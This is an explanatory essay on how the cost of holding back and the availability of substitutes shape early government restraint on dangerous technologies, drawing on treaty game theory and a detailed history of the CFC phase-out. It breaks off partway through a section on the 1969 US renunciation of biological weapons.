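# How the Cost of Restraint and the Availability of Substitutes Affect Early Action on Dangerous Technology

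## Why would the cost of holding back decide how early governments act?

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, build or use a technology, or to do so more slowly or only in part. Governments have practised it with chemicals that damage the ozone layer, biological weapons and many less well-known inventions, and some now debate it for artificial intelligence. Restraint counts as early action when a government adopts it while the harm is still uncertain or has not yet occurred on a large scale. A common explanation is that governments act early when they give up little by doing so, often because a substitute supplies most of what the dangerous technology offered. Economists and political scientists developed formal versions of this idea in the 1990s while studying environmental treaties.

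States and firms have also held back for reasons other than cost. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that they delayed or dropped, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet "internet". Maas attributes some of these decisions to expense or redundancy, and others to bureaucratic infighting, diplomatic haggling, treaty commitments or real worry about risk. He also warns that people looking back at an abandoned technology assume it never could have worked, and so that giving it up cost nothing. A fair test of the cost explanation therefore needs a measure of cost that does not depend on what the government went on to do.

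### What restraint costs, and whom

Suppose a country bans a pesticide because it may cause cancer. Its farmers harvest less, which is the forgone benefit. They also buy new equipment and learn other methods, which is the cost of adjustment. The cost of verification includes testing crops and inspecting warehouses, and if the ban rests on a treaty, foreign governments want proof of compliance too. Farmers abroad who still spray can undersell those who have stopped. This is a relative cost, which is what an actor loses compared with a rival who does not hold back. It can disappear if the rival holds back too, and between military rivals it can outweigh all the other costs.

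These parts add up to the cost to society, but the people who decide weigh their own losses, such as votes for a minister or sales for a company. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article that looks back over forty years of risk regulation, describes the usual pattern: the benefits of an innovation are concrete, immediate and private, while its harms are diffuse, delayed and collective. A ban that costs society 3 may therefore fail if the whole loss falls on one well-connected industry, while one that costs 30 may pass if the loss is spread thinly or the people in charge gain from the ban. Maas's list includes a case where some of the people in charge did gain, that of French hovertrains, which he says were dropped because of conflicts of interest within the state elite.

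Governments also decide based on the cost they expect, which may be very different from the actual cost. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) studies patents on replacements for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. She argues that governments sign agreements when they expect costs to be low, but someone must then do the research that makes them low. The agreement itself can prompt that research. Economists use the term induced innovation for cases where a rule or price makes an old technology more expensive to use, so inventors look for alternatives.

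### What counts as a substitute

A substitute provides most of the benefit of the restrained technology with less of its danger. A candidate has to pass four tests, because it can exist and still do little to lower the cost of restraint.

Substitutes differ in performance, price and readiness. Performance depends on the use. A roll-on deodorant can replace a spray can with little loss, but it can't replace the CFCs in a refrigerator. The price includes the cost of replacing or refitting equipment that people already own. Readiness also matters. Dugoua notes that the molecules that would replace CFCs had been known to chemists on paper for decades, but firms still had to learn how toxic they were and how to make and use them in commercial products.

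The fourth test is who can sell the substitute. A firm that makes both the old product and the new one may lose little from a ban, or even profit, whereas a firm that makes only the old one loses its business. If a powerful company can't sell the substitute, a ban can cost it a lot even when the cost to society is low. National governments respond to the same incentive. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, report that in negotiations over the ozone layer and acid rain, an interest in selling pollution-control technology led countries to favour stricter rules.

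### When it pays to hold back alone

The simplest version of the cost explanation is a comparison of two numbers. An actor that thinks only of itself holds back if

probability of harm × its own share of the avoided harm > its cost of restraint.

If a government thinks a technology has a 5 percent chance of doing harm worth 100, all of it to its own country, and restraint would prevent that harm entirely, the expected benefit of restraint is 5. The government will hold back if restraint costs 4 and carry on if it costs 6. If later evidence raises the probability to 50 percent, it will accept any cost below 50.

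A government that acts early has to decide while the probability of harm still looks low, so under the rule it will hold back only if it gives up little by doing so. It will give up even less when the harm falls mostly on others. A country that would suffer a tenth of the damage counts 10 instead of 100, and at a probability of 5 percent it will give up no more than 0.5. If its restraint would prevent only half the harm because other countries carry on, that limit falls to 0.25.

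A high cost can be justified even when harm is unlikely, if the possible harm is large enough. For example, a 5 percent chance of a harm of 10,000 justifies a cost of up to 500 in the same units. The cost explanation therefore depends on the size of the possible harm as well as the cost of restraint, because it assumes the harm is not so large that even a small chance of it outweighs the cost.

### Ten countries and a treaty

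Many dangerous technologies threaten people far beyond the country that uses them. Suppose each of ten identical countries gains 10, after allowing for the probability of harm, whenever any one of them holds back. One country's restraint is then worth 100 to the group and 10 to the country that holds back.

If restraint costs each country 6, all of them hold back without any agreement, since each gains 10 from its own restraint. If it costs 120, nobody should hold back, because one country's restraint benefits the whole group by only 100. Cooperation is hard when the cost is between 10 and 100. At a cost of 60, a country that holds back alone loses 50. If all ten hold back, each gains 100 and ends up 40 ahead after the cost. But a country that quits while the other nine continue ends up 90 ahead, because it still benefits from their restraint and bears no cost itself. Each country therefore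 wants an agreement but would do better if only the others kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma and call the quitter a free rider.

A court could enforce the bargain within a country, but the economist Scott Barrett emphasises in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) that no such court exists between countries, which join treaties voluntarily and may leave them. He had examined the consequences in a much-cited earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A self-enforcing treaty is one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett found that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little to improve on what the countries would have done without them.

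A later and simpler model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) shows why. Each country either holds back or does not. The members of a treaty decide together and hold back only if they benefit as a group. With *k* members and the numbers above, each member gains 10*k* and gives up 60, so they benefit once *k* is greater than 6. The treaty therefore settles at seven members, who each net 10, while the three outsiders each net 70. If a member left, the remaining six would no longer benefit from holding back and would stop, so the country that left would net nothing instead of 10. This keeps the seven in the treaty. An eighth country has no reason to join, since its net gain would fall from 70 to 20.

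The same method works for any cost between 10 and 100. The number of members is the smallest whole number above one-tenth of the cost.

| Cost to each country | Countries that hold back | Total net gain reached | Total net gain if all ten held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10, without a treaty | 940 | 940 |
| 15 | 2 | 170 | 850 |
| 60 | 7 | 280 | 400 |
| 95 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

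In the middle rows, counterintuitively, more countries sign when there is less to gain. At a cost of 95, all ten countries sign, but the treaty achieves almost nothing because there was almost nothing to gain. At a cost of 15, the possible gain is enormous, but only two sign. Those two benefit enough from restraint to keep it up whatever the rest do, so the others can stay outside without fear that the treaty will collapse. Barrett concludes that the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small, that is, "when a global agreement isn't really needed".

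A small reduction in cost can therefore have a quite different effect from a large one, depending on whether the cost falls below a single country's own benefit from holding back. Suppose that the cost of 60 consists entirely of forgone benefits. A substitute that preserves nine-tenths of those benefits lowers the cost to 6, and each country then holds back for its own sake, without a treaty. A substitute that preserves three-quarters lowers the cost only to 15. Countries still need a treaty, and in Barrett's model fewer of them hold back than before.

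The odd result at 15 deserves some suspicion because it depends on identical countries facing an all-or-nothing choice, and Barrett says that real countries differ. A paper from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, models ten countries that choose how much pollution to cut, with each extra unit costing more than the last. They cut 400 units in total when acting separately and would cut 4,000 if they acted as one. A self-enforcing treaty attracts three members and raises the total to 640. Other assumptions about costs and benefits produce anything from no members to full membership, but full membership among many countries appears only where the treaty adds little. The general pessimism about treaties is therefore much less sensitive to the assumptions than the exact number of signatories is.

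Barrett argues that governments would not carry out a threat to abandon cooperation for ever if one of them cheated. In theory, because governments meet repeatedly, that threat would keep any number of patient countries in line. But after one country cheated, all of them, including the victims, would do better by forgiving and starting again, and a would-be cheat knows this. When Barrett allows only threats that the victims would want to carry out, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation at a cost of 60 is again seven.

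Small groups of governments can agree to hold back together. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (for Canada) agreed to stop hunting fur seals in the open sea. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes the treaty as a success and explains that Japan and Canada received a share of the seals taken on land, and that any party could end the whole agreement if a violation went unremedied. That threat was believable because there were only four parties. By contrast, the International Plant Protection Convention, which had 81 signatories when the FAO wrote the chapter, required little more than a national plant-protection office and a standard certificate.

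Trade sanctions are another possible solution. If some countries restrain an activity, it may move to countries that do not, a problem known as leakage. Barrett points out that leakage weakens countries that act alone but makes the threat of sanctions more believable, because members of an agreement protect themselves by shutting out non-members' goods.

Barrett places the ozone treaty mostly in the easy zone, at least for rich countries. The FAO chapter cites a 1988 American government estimate that if the United States alone made the treaty's cuts, it would gain $1,373 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. Dugoua accepts the model's logic but objects that it treats cost as fixed. If each round of restraint makes the next one cheaper, low cost is partly a result of early action as well as a cause of it, and a modest first agreement can bring within reach a target that nobody would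 have signed at the start.

### Why some countries push and others drag

Real countries differ, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta built their explanation on those differences. In a 1994 article, whose argument they restated and defended in 2002, they sorted countries by how vulnerable they are to environmental damage and how much it would cost them to cut their pollution. These two measures correspond roughly to the two sides of the decision rule.

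In this scheme, countries with high vulnerability and low costs should be "pushers" for strict international rules, and those with low vulnerability and high costs should be "draggers". Countries where both are low are "bystanders", with little reason to demand action and little to lose from it. Countries where both are high are "intermediates", with good reason to want protection but high costs to achieve it. When technical progress lowers those costs, intermediates and draggers should come to accept stricter rules.

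The evidence is mixed. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that the scheme predicted most positions in the ozone talks, and that countries accepted more demanding rules as costs fell. On acid rain, it explained the pushers well, but countries in the other three groups mostly stayed passive. When another researcher applied it to climate policy, 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. Interviews about climate policy in five industrialised countries found that political leaders in Germany, Japan and the Netherlands had pressed for cuts regardless of cost or evidence of damage. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also acknowledge that "high" and "low" are relative to the other countries in the same negotiation, so the labels become arbitrary when countries differ little.

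Some critics wanted to drop vulnerability and explain policy by cost alone. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta answer that there would then be no reason to accept an expensive remedy. In the early 1980s, Germans learned how badly their own forests had suffered, and this change in the perceived danger was enough to change West Germany's policy on acid rain.

### Acting early or waiting to learn

New evidence takes time, and the cost of restraint may change while a government waits for it. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In terms of the decision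 rule, the probability and the cost rise together, and a government that waits for the probability to rise may find that the cost has risen more.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the cost of holding back rises because people and institutions adjust their habits to a technology, and companies and voters acquire an interest in keeping it. Substitutes may also lose money and attention. Maas gives the example of early choices in computing, which may have drawn both away from one line of AI research for decades.

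The dilemma is a tendency with many exceptions. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions its assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and the record of regulation also gives reason for doubt. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new machine may do harm through fumes or waste whose effects scientists already understand, so regulators need not wait for deaths before they act. Costs can also fall over time. Advocates of pollution control often lost at first and won later, after engineers had shown that the controls worked at moderate expense. But catching up later is good enough only if nature suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime.

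Collingridge advised keeping technologies correctable. Genus and Stirling describe his preference for keeping several technical options open and for building many small installations rather than a few huge ones. Both mean giving something up now so that restraint will require less sacrifice later.

Economics offers an argument against acting early. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes quasi-option value as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the earlier example, the possible harm is 100, its probability is 5 percent, and restraint has an unrecoverable cost of 4. Acting now yields an expected gain of 1, so it passes the simple rule. But if a year of research will reveal for certain whether the technology is dangerous, a government that waits will bear the cost only if the danger is real. Its expected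 gain is then 5 percent of 96, or 4.8, which is much more than it would gain by acting now.

That calculation assumes that delay does no damage. If some of the harm becomes unavoidable during the year, and if restraint becomes more expensive as Collingridge feared, then acting now is better when

cost now < probability of harm × (harm locked in by delay + cost of restraint later).

At 5 percent, restraint that costs 4 passes this stricter test only if the harm locked in by a year's delay and the later cost of restraint add up to more than 80. Restraint that costs 1 passes if they add up to more than 20. Suppose a year's delay locks in harm of 15 and raises the later cost to 10, for a total of 25. A government facing a cost of 1 should then act at once, and a government facing a cost of 4 should wait, although both should act under the simple rule. A lower cost makes restraint easier to justify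 in itself and also reduces what a government gains by waiting.

Waiting is less valuable if the research is inconclusive, or if the harm appears only once the technology is in wide use, because the public is then exposed to it while governments wait. The argument for waiting can also favour restraint. The OECD notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy can be irreversible. For example, a company cannot recover what it spent on single-purpose equipment, and a lost species does not return. A pause that a government can lift next year is itself a way of waiting for information, though it means forgoing a year of benefits and losing whatever ground a rival gains. Saphores and Carr modelled the choice for a pollutant that accumulates. They found that the two kinds of irreversibility favoured opposite policies and gave no simple answer when there was little uncertainty about the environment,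 but that cutting emissions immediately was best when there was enough uncertainty.

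## Were substitutes for CFCs ready before governments acted?

The phase-out of CFCs is the best-known example of governments restricting a dangerous technology early because doing so was cheap. In Montreal in 1987, they agreed to halve their use of CFCs while scientists were still arguing over whether the chemicals had caused the thinning of the ozone layer above Antarctica. Three years later, they agreed to stop using them entirely. According to one account, good substitutes were already available, so governments gave up very little. According to another, firms developed the substitutes because of the treaty.

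CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. From around 1930 they replaced refrigerants that could catch fire or poison people, and manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow plastic foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007) describes the two reactions that follow. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to another oxygen atom and can react with more ozone, so a small amount of chlorine could destroy a lot of ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

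### Spray cans were the easy part

In the mid-1970s, deodorants, hairsprays and similar products accounted for about half of the world's ozone-damaging emissions and were easy to replace. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, describe how S.C. Johnson, an American consumer-goods company, switched to hydrocarbon propellants and advertised the change. Competitors followed with pumps, roll-ons and sticks. The alternatives were so much cheaper that the Mexican aerosol industry later led its own switch.

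According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), American consumers had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from non-essential sprays in 1978. After the ban, production of these sprays fell by nearly 95 percent. Dugoua counts this as restraint at zero cost because it required little research.

The ban did cost the chemical companies money. DuPont was then the world's largest CFC producer, and Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) found in *There's Money in the Air* that the switch had put as much as a quarter of its CFC business at risk. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market, and spare capacity kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont had campaigned hard against restrictions, but the companies that filled aerosol cans could sell the substitute, and they had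 begun to switch away from CFCs before the regulators acted.

European governments had the same substitutes available but refused to follow. Andersen and colleagues point out that European firms were selling CFC-free sprays in the United States while insisting at home that no alternative existed. Sunstein attributes the refusal to weak public concern and to the influence of producers, above all Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, where CFC exports earned foreign currency. A nearly free substitute was therefore not enough to produce early action where governments gave more weight to producers' losses than to the cost to consumers.

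### Why refrigerators were harder

A propellant only has to push the contents out of a can, and a pump can do that. A refrigerant has to evaporate and condense at the right temperatures inside a particular machine, without damaging its parts, and be safe in a kitchen or a car. No mechanical device could do this, so chemists looked for molecules that resembled CFCs but contained less chlorine.

CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32. Substitutes of this type that still contain chlorine are called HCFCs, and those without it are called HFCs. The most promising replacement for CFC-12 was another HFC, HFC-134a, because its vapour pressure was similar and existing equipment would need little change.

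By the mid-1980s, only two of the candidate substitutes for CFCs had reached commercial production, HCFC-22 on a large scale and HCFC-142b on a small one. Neither could replace CFCs in most cooling equipment.

In 1980 the EPA proposed to restrict the remaining uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise producers and users into a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and American industry blocked the proposal. The scientific case then weakened. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but in 1982 and 1983 it lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. Members of the American delegation to the ozone talks said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known this in 1977.

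Manufacturers also closed their research programmes on substitutes around 1981, because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. DuPont had spent some $70 million on this research in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Both sides of the decision rule had moved against restraint, because the harm looked smaller and the United States had already made the cheap reductions.

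### DuPont changes sides

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone above Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. The loss was much faster than any model had predicted, and for the next two years nobody could prove whether industrial chlorine or a natural process was responsible. But the image of a hole in the sky revived political pressure to restrict CFCs.

In 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the company's position on CFCs. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the decline in aerosols, and they calculated that further growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They concluded that CFC production should not increase any further. Senior managers agreed, and that September DuPont announced its support for international limits. It also revived its research on substitutes.

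Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, argue that the company also saw a commercial opportunity. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were commodity chemicals that earned little, and large customers demanded discounts. The substitutes required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, so only a few firms would be able to make them, and they could charge more. But no customer would pay the higher price while CFCs remained on sale. DuPont could have this market only if governments everywhere restricted CFCs, so that European producers could not keep selling them.

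DuPont executives denied that money had influenced them and said they had followed the science. Both motives probably mattered, as did the fear of strict American regulation. Steed and the Alliance's director expected such regulation if industry did nothing, and an international treaty seemed likely to be milder. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so the company risked little money if it was wrong.

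Estimates of what the substitutes would cost varied. Around 1981, manufacturers estimated that they would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. In 1987, experts convened by the EPA estimated that they would cost three to five times as much to produce. Maxwell and Briscoe report projections that they would sell for five to ten times as much. The estimates differ partly because a producer with few competitors can charge more for a chemical than it costs to make, and DuPont expected to profit from that difference.

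Even at the higher ratios, a substitute would add little to the price of a refrigerator. CFCs sold for between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram in 1987. At three to five times that price, a substitute would add between $2.60 and $7 to the cost of a machine that held one kilogram. While CFCs were still on sale, a manufacturer had no reason to pay the difference. Once a rule applied to all its competitors, it could include the extra few dollars in the price of the appliance. The price gap that ended research in 1981 was therefore no great obstacle to a phase-out.

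### What the United States expected to pay

Within the Reagan administration, the EPA wanted strict limits and the White House budget office did not. The president's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle the dispute by comparing costs with benefits. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo of 15 May 1987, Moore (1987) asked for a paragraph on this comparison in the briefing for the decision. The text in the National Security Archive puts the benefit of a freeze and a 20 percent cut at $328 billion, and that of a further 30 percent cut at $106 billion. These sums covered only avoided deaths from skin cancer, and the Council judged them much larger than the costs.

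The EPA published its full figures the following year. The table, from its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), shows benefits and costs to the United States up to 2075, in billions of 1985 dollars. Halons are chemicals related to CFCs and used to put out fires.

| Policy | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide freeze on CFCs | 3,314 | 7 |
| 20 percent cut | 3,396 | 12 |
| 50 percent cut | 3,488 | 13 |
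| 80 percent cut | 3,553 | 22 |
| 50 percent cut and a freeze on halons (close to the Montreal terms) | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same, by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |

Almost all the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, each of which the EPA valued at $3 million. It discounted future benefits by only 2 percent a year, which gives distant harms a lot of weight. At 6 percent, the value of the avoided deaths was still about twelve times the cost of the Montreal terms. The costs in the table assume that industry adapted quickly. Under more pessimistic assumptions, the strictest policy the EPA considered would cost $65 billion.

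On these numbers, the United States would still have gained by acting alone even if restraint had cost sixty times as much. The size of the expected harm therefore explains the American position at least as well as the low cost does. Sunstein adds that the low cost weakened resistance from the public and from business. Chance also played a part. Reagan overruled opponents within his own administration, and some accounts connect this with his operations for skin cancer.

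The EPA expected much of the early reduction to come from recycling, plugging leaks and cleaning with less solvent, so its estimates did not depend on the chemical substitutes arriving on time. If industry adopted these methods quickly, a delay in the substitutes would hardly matter, because conservation was usually cheaper. The EPA did worry that producers might cause such a delay, because scarcity under a quota would raise the price of the CFCs they could still sell. It estimated that the higher prices would transfer between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion from consumers by 2000.

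### The treaty and its trade measures

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC use at the 1986 level from 1989, cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by 50 percent from 1998, and froze halons from about 1992. The 50 percent cut was a compromise between an American proposal for a 95 percent cut and a European proposal for a freeze.

The protocol also barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. Members threatened to refuse those countries' products containing CFCs and, later, products made with CFCs. A country that stayed out to attract CFC factories would therefore lose its best customers. These restrictions reduced leakage and the advantage of free riding, the two problems that make Barrett pessimistic about treaties. They were especially effective because, as Andersen and colleagues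 note, much of the CFC use in poorer countries was in multinational-owned factories that exported to treaty members.

Poorer countries also received concessions. They could increase their CFC use for ten years before having to cut it, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay their extra costs. China and India had argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced more than 90 percent of its CFCs. Without help, restraint would have cost them too much, whatever it cost the United States.

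### From half to all

In 1987 neither the producers nor the industries that used CFCs believed a complete phase-out was feasible. In March 1988 a scientific panel organised by NASA firmly linked CFCs to ozone loss and found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Falkner argues that this was a choice and not a simple response to the science, since the company could have defended the Montreal Protocol's limits as a reasonable precaution. Hoechst, the largest German producer, followed at the end of the year. The protocol's members agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they tightened the rules again and added controls on HCFCs. American production of CFCs had ended by 1996.

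Forecasts of where CFCs would be hardest to replace were often wrong. Electronics firms, which used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, had called it essential, and chemical companies warned that it would be harder to replace than the refrigerants. But in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a partner announced that a naturally derived cleaner could replace it. Other firms found ways to make boards that needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and the electronics industry became one of the first to stop using ozone-damaging chemicals completely.

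In refrigeration, by contrast, the use of ozone-damaging chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990, because manufacturers waited for the chemical companies to supply a replacement. Car makers helped to end the delay by jointly promising to adopt HFC-134a as soon as they could buy it. Their promise gave producers the confidence to build plants well before the treaty required them to.

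### Did the treaty produce the substitutes?

Sunstein and the economist Geoffrey Heal are among those who think substitutes were largely ready by 1987. Sunstein writes that industry's position shifted in 1986 "apparently as a result of significant progress in producing safe substitutes". Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* adds that DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. European producers suspected at the time that the Americans had made a secret breakthrough.

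Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed that the treaty had pushed industry to do things it had recently considered impossible. The policy scholar Edward Parson's history of the negotiations supports him on an important point by showing that firms had abandoned their research years earlier. But Benedick's evidence was a few press reports, and until recently nobody had measured how much research the treaty prompted.

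Dugoua counted patents and scientific articles naming any of 14 molecules that experts of the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Both counts were low and nearly flat before 1987 and climbed steeply afterwards.

Chemical research might have been growing anyway, so she compared the CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. She selected the 28 pollutants whose earlier trends were closest to those of the substitutes. If something other than ozone policy had caused the growth, the growth should have appeared in both groups.

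Research on CFC substitutes increased after the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Between 1988 and 1992, the average substitute gained about 21 more patents a year relative to the pollutants used for comparison, a rise of almost 400 percent from its earlier average of 5.4. Articles rose by more than 500 percent. The effect became statistically clear in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, a plausible delay for research that began after the treaty.

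These figures come from treating the 14 molecules as independent, but about 40 percent of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua therefore repeated the test by counting the documents that mentioned any of the 14 and comparing them with a synthetic control, a weighted average of pollutants that had followed the same path before the treaty. By this method, patents rose by about 135 percent and articles by about 180 percent. These smaller estimates are safer to quote because they count each document once.

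The timing of patents also suggests that firms had not been hiding finished substitutes. If they had, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market, before a competitor did, but Dugoua found only a gradual rise in the monthly figures. Secrecy would have been difficult anyway, because firms had to test the chemicals with their customers. 87 percent of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987 had never patented one before. DuPont and its competitor Allied did file some influential patents within weeks of the signing, which suggests a head start, but most of their work came later.

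She also considered whether consumers had driven the research. Six of the molecules had only industrial uses that the public never saw, such as precision cleaning, yet patents for almost all of them also rose sharply.

The comparison cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of other things that affected CFCs but not the other pollutants after 1987. The scientific findings of March 1988 came only six months after the signing, and new American legislation followed in 1990. Dugoua accepts that her estimates include the effects of the later amendments and the national laws that put them into effect. The estimates therefore measure the combined effect of a series of restrictions that began with the 1987 treaty, along with some effect of the scientific findings.

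Even so, the results show that industry had not finished developing substitutes before governments acted. Chemists did know which molecules to try, and pumps, recycling and more careful handling could achieve much of a 50 percent cut. Substitutes were ready for most of the cuts governments agreed to in 1987, but not for those they agreed to in 1990.

### What the phase-out cost

*The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, forecast that the phase-out would cost between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion over a decade for refrigeration and air conditioning in the United States alone. Sunstein reports that new technology made the actual cost lower than even the EPA had expected. He also adapts a 1997 Canadian study that put the worldwide cost at $235 billion between 1987 and 2060, and the benefits at more than $1.1 trillion.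 The $235 billion covers more countries and much deeper cuts than the EPA's estimate of $21 billion, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether the EPA was right.

DuPont says it spent $500 million developing substitutes, and its profits were less certain than it had hoped. The electronics industry switched to other cleaning methods, which destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, which DuPont had planned to use to meet up to 40 percent of future demand. About 85 percent of the former uses of ozone-damaging chemicals eventually disappeared or switched to methods that need no fluorine compounds. This was good for society, since the cheapest substitute was often no chemical at all, but it disappointed DuPont, which had supported the treaty partly to sell chemicals.

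### A flawed replacement

HFCs do almost no harm to ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Maxwell and Briscoe reported in 1997 that some car executives already doubted whether HFC-134a would remain acceptable. HCFCs had caused similar concern earlier. Scientists warned in 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon prove unacceptable. Falkner finds that industry and officials largely ignored the warning because they wanted a replacement quickly.

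Once companies had invested in these chemicals, they had a reason to defend them. DuPont told Congress that limits on HCFCs would discourage investment and prolong the use of CFCs. Hydrocarbons were another option for small refrigerators. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build models that used them, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90 percent of the German household market. American safety rules kept them out of the United States, where manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a.

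Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to reduce HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, almost thirty years after the original treaty. The switch from CFCs had still helped the climate, because CFCs are even stronger greenhouse gases than HFCs. Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2010 the treaty was preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. But an estimate of the cost of restraint will be too low if it assumes a substitute is safe and the substitute later has to be replaced.

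### How a modest first step lowered the cost of the next

A simple example illustrates Dugoua's argument about falling costs. Suppose that halving CFC use would cost a country 4 units and bring it 10 in benefits, while eliminating the rest would cost 30 and bring another 10. The country will agree to the first step and reject the second. If firms' research to comply with the first step reduces the cost of the second to 8, the country will accept that too, even though its view of the danger has not changed.

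By the EPA's figures, deeper cuts in CFCs were justified for the United States from the start. An 80 percent cut would have cost $9 billion more than a 50 percent cut and brought $65 billion more in benefits. But industry and most European governments did not consider such cuts feasible until new technology was developed. ICI, for example, led the resistance in the 1980s but came to support a phase-out once it saw a market for its own substitutes.

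Modest rules don't always spur work on substitutes. The 1978 aerosol ban was binding, yet patents on the 14 molecules stayed flat for years afterward. The ban covered a single use for which alternatives already existed, and it gave refrigerator makers no reason to expect limits on their own use of CFCs. The Montreal Protocol limited the total supply, so all users had to compete for a shrinking quantity, and its trade measures kept them from buying elsewhere. Governments could agree to it in 1987 because the first half of the cuts looked cheap. The remaining cuts became cheap enough to agree on because firms believed that the limits would hold.

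## What did the United States give up when it renounced biological weapons?

The CFC phase-out needed dozens of governments to agree and firms to replace products that people used every day. President Richard Nixon had an easier task in November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. His own government owned the weapons, consumers didn't use them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The usual explanation, that he gave up something of little military value, is mostly right. But the weapons had little value to a country with a nuclear arsenal, and a poorer country might have found them very valuable.

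Nixon ended a biological weapons programme that had begun in 1942. *Biological warfare* (2000), a review essay by the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme as a success by then. The army had the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, both of which can kill, three other microbes that make people too ill to fight, and two toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. It kept them in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. The renunciation did not come early in the life of the technology, but it was early action in the sense that no country had yet used such weapons on a large scale in war, unless one counts Japan's attacks on Chinese towns with plague-infected fleas in 1940.

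### The review of 1969

Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of chemical and biological weapons to grow. According to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), the Vietnam War had increased that criticism and the administration felt an urgent need to respond.

In October the staff of the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, summarised the case against biological weapons. Their effects were hard to predict and to confine to a target. The agents decayed in storage, so the army had to keep replacing them. Replacing wheat rust alone, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year. Biological weapons would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war. Retaliating with them would also take too long, because the United States would first have to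 detect an attack, then deliver its own agents and wait for people to fall ill. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Weapons that only made people ill might help against an unprepared enemy that could not strike back, but only if the United States used them first.

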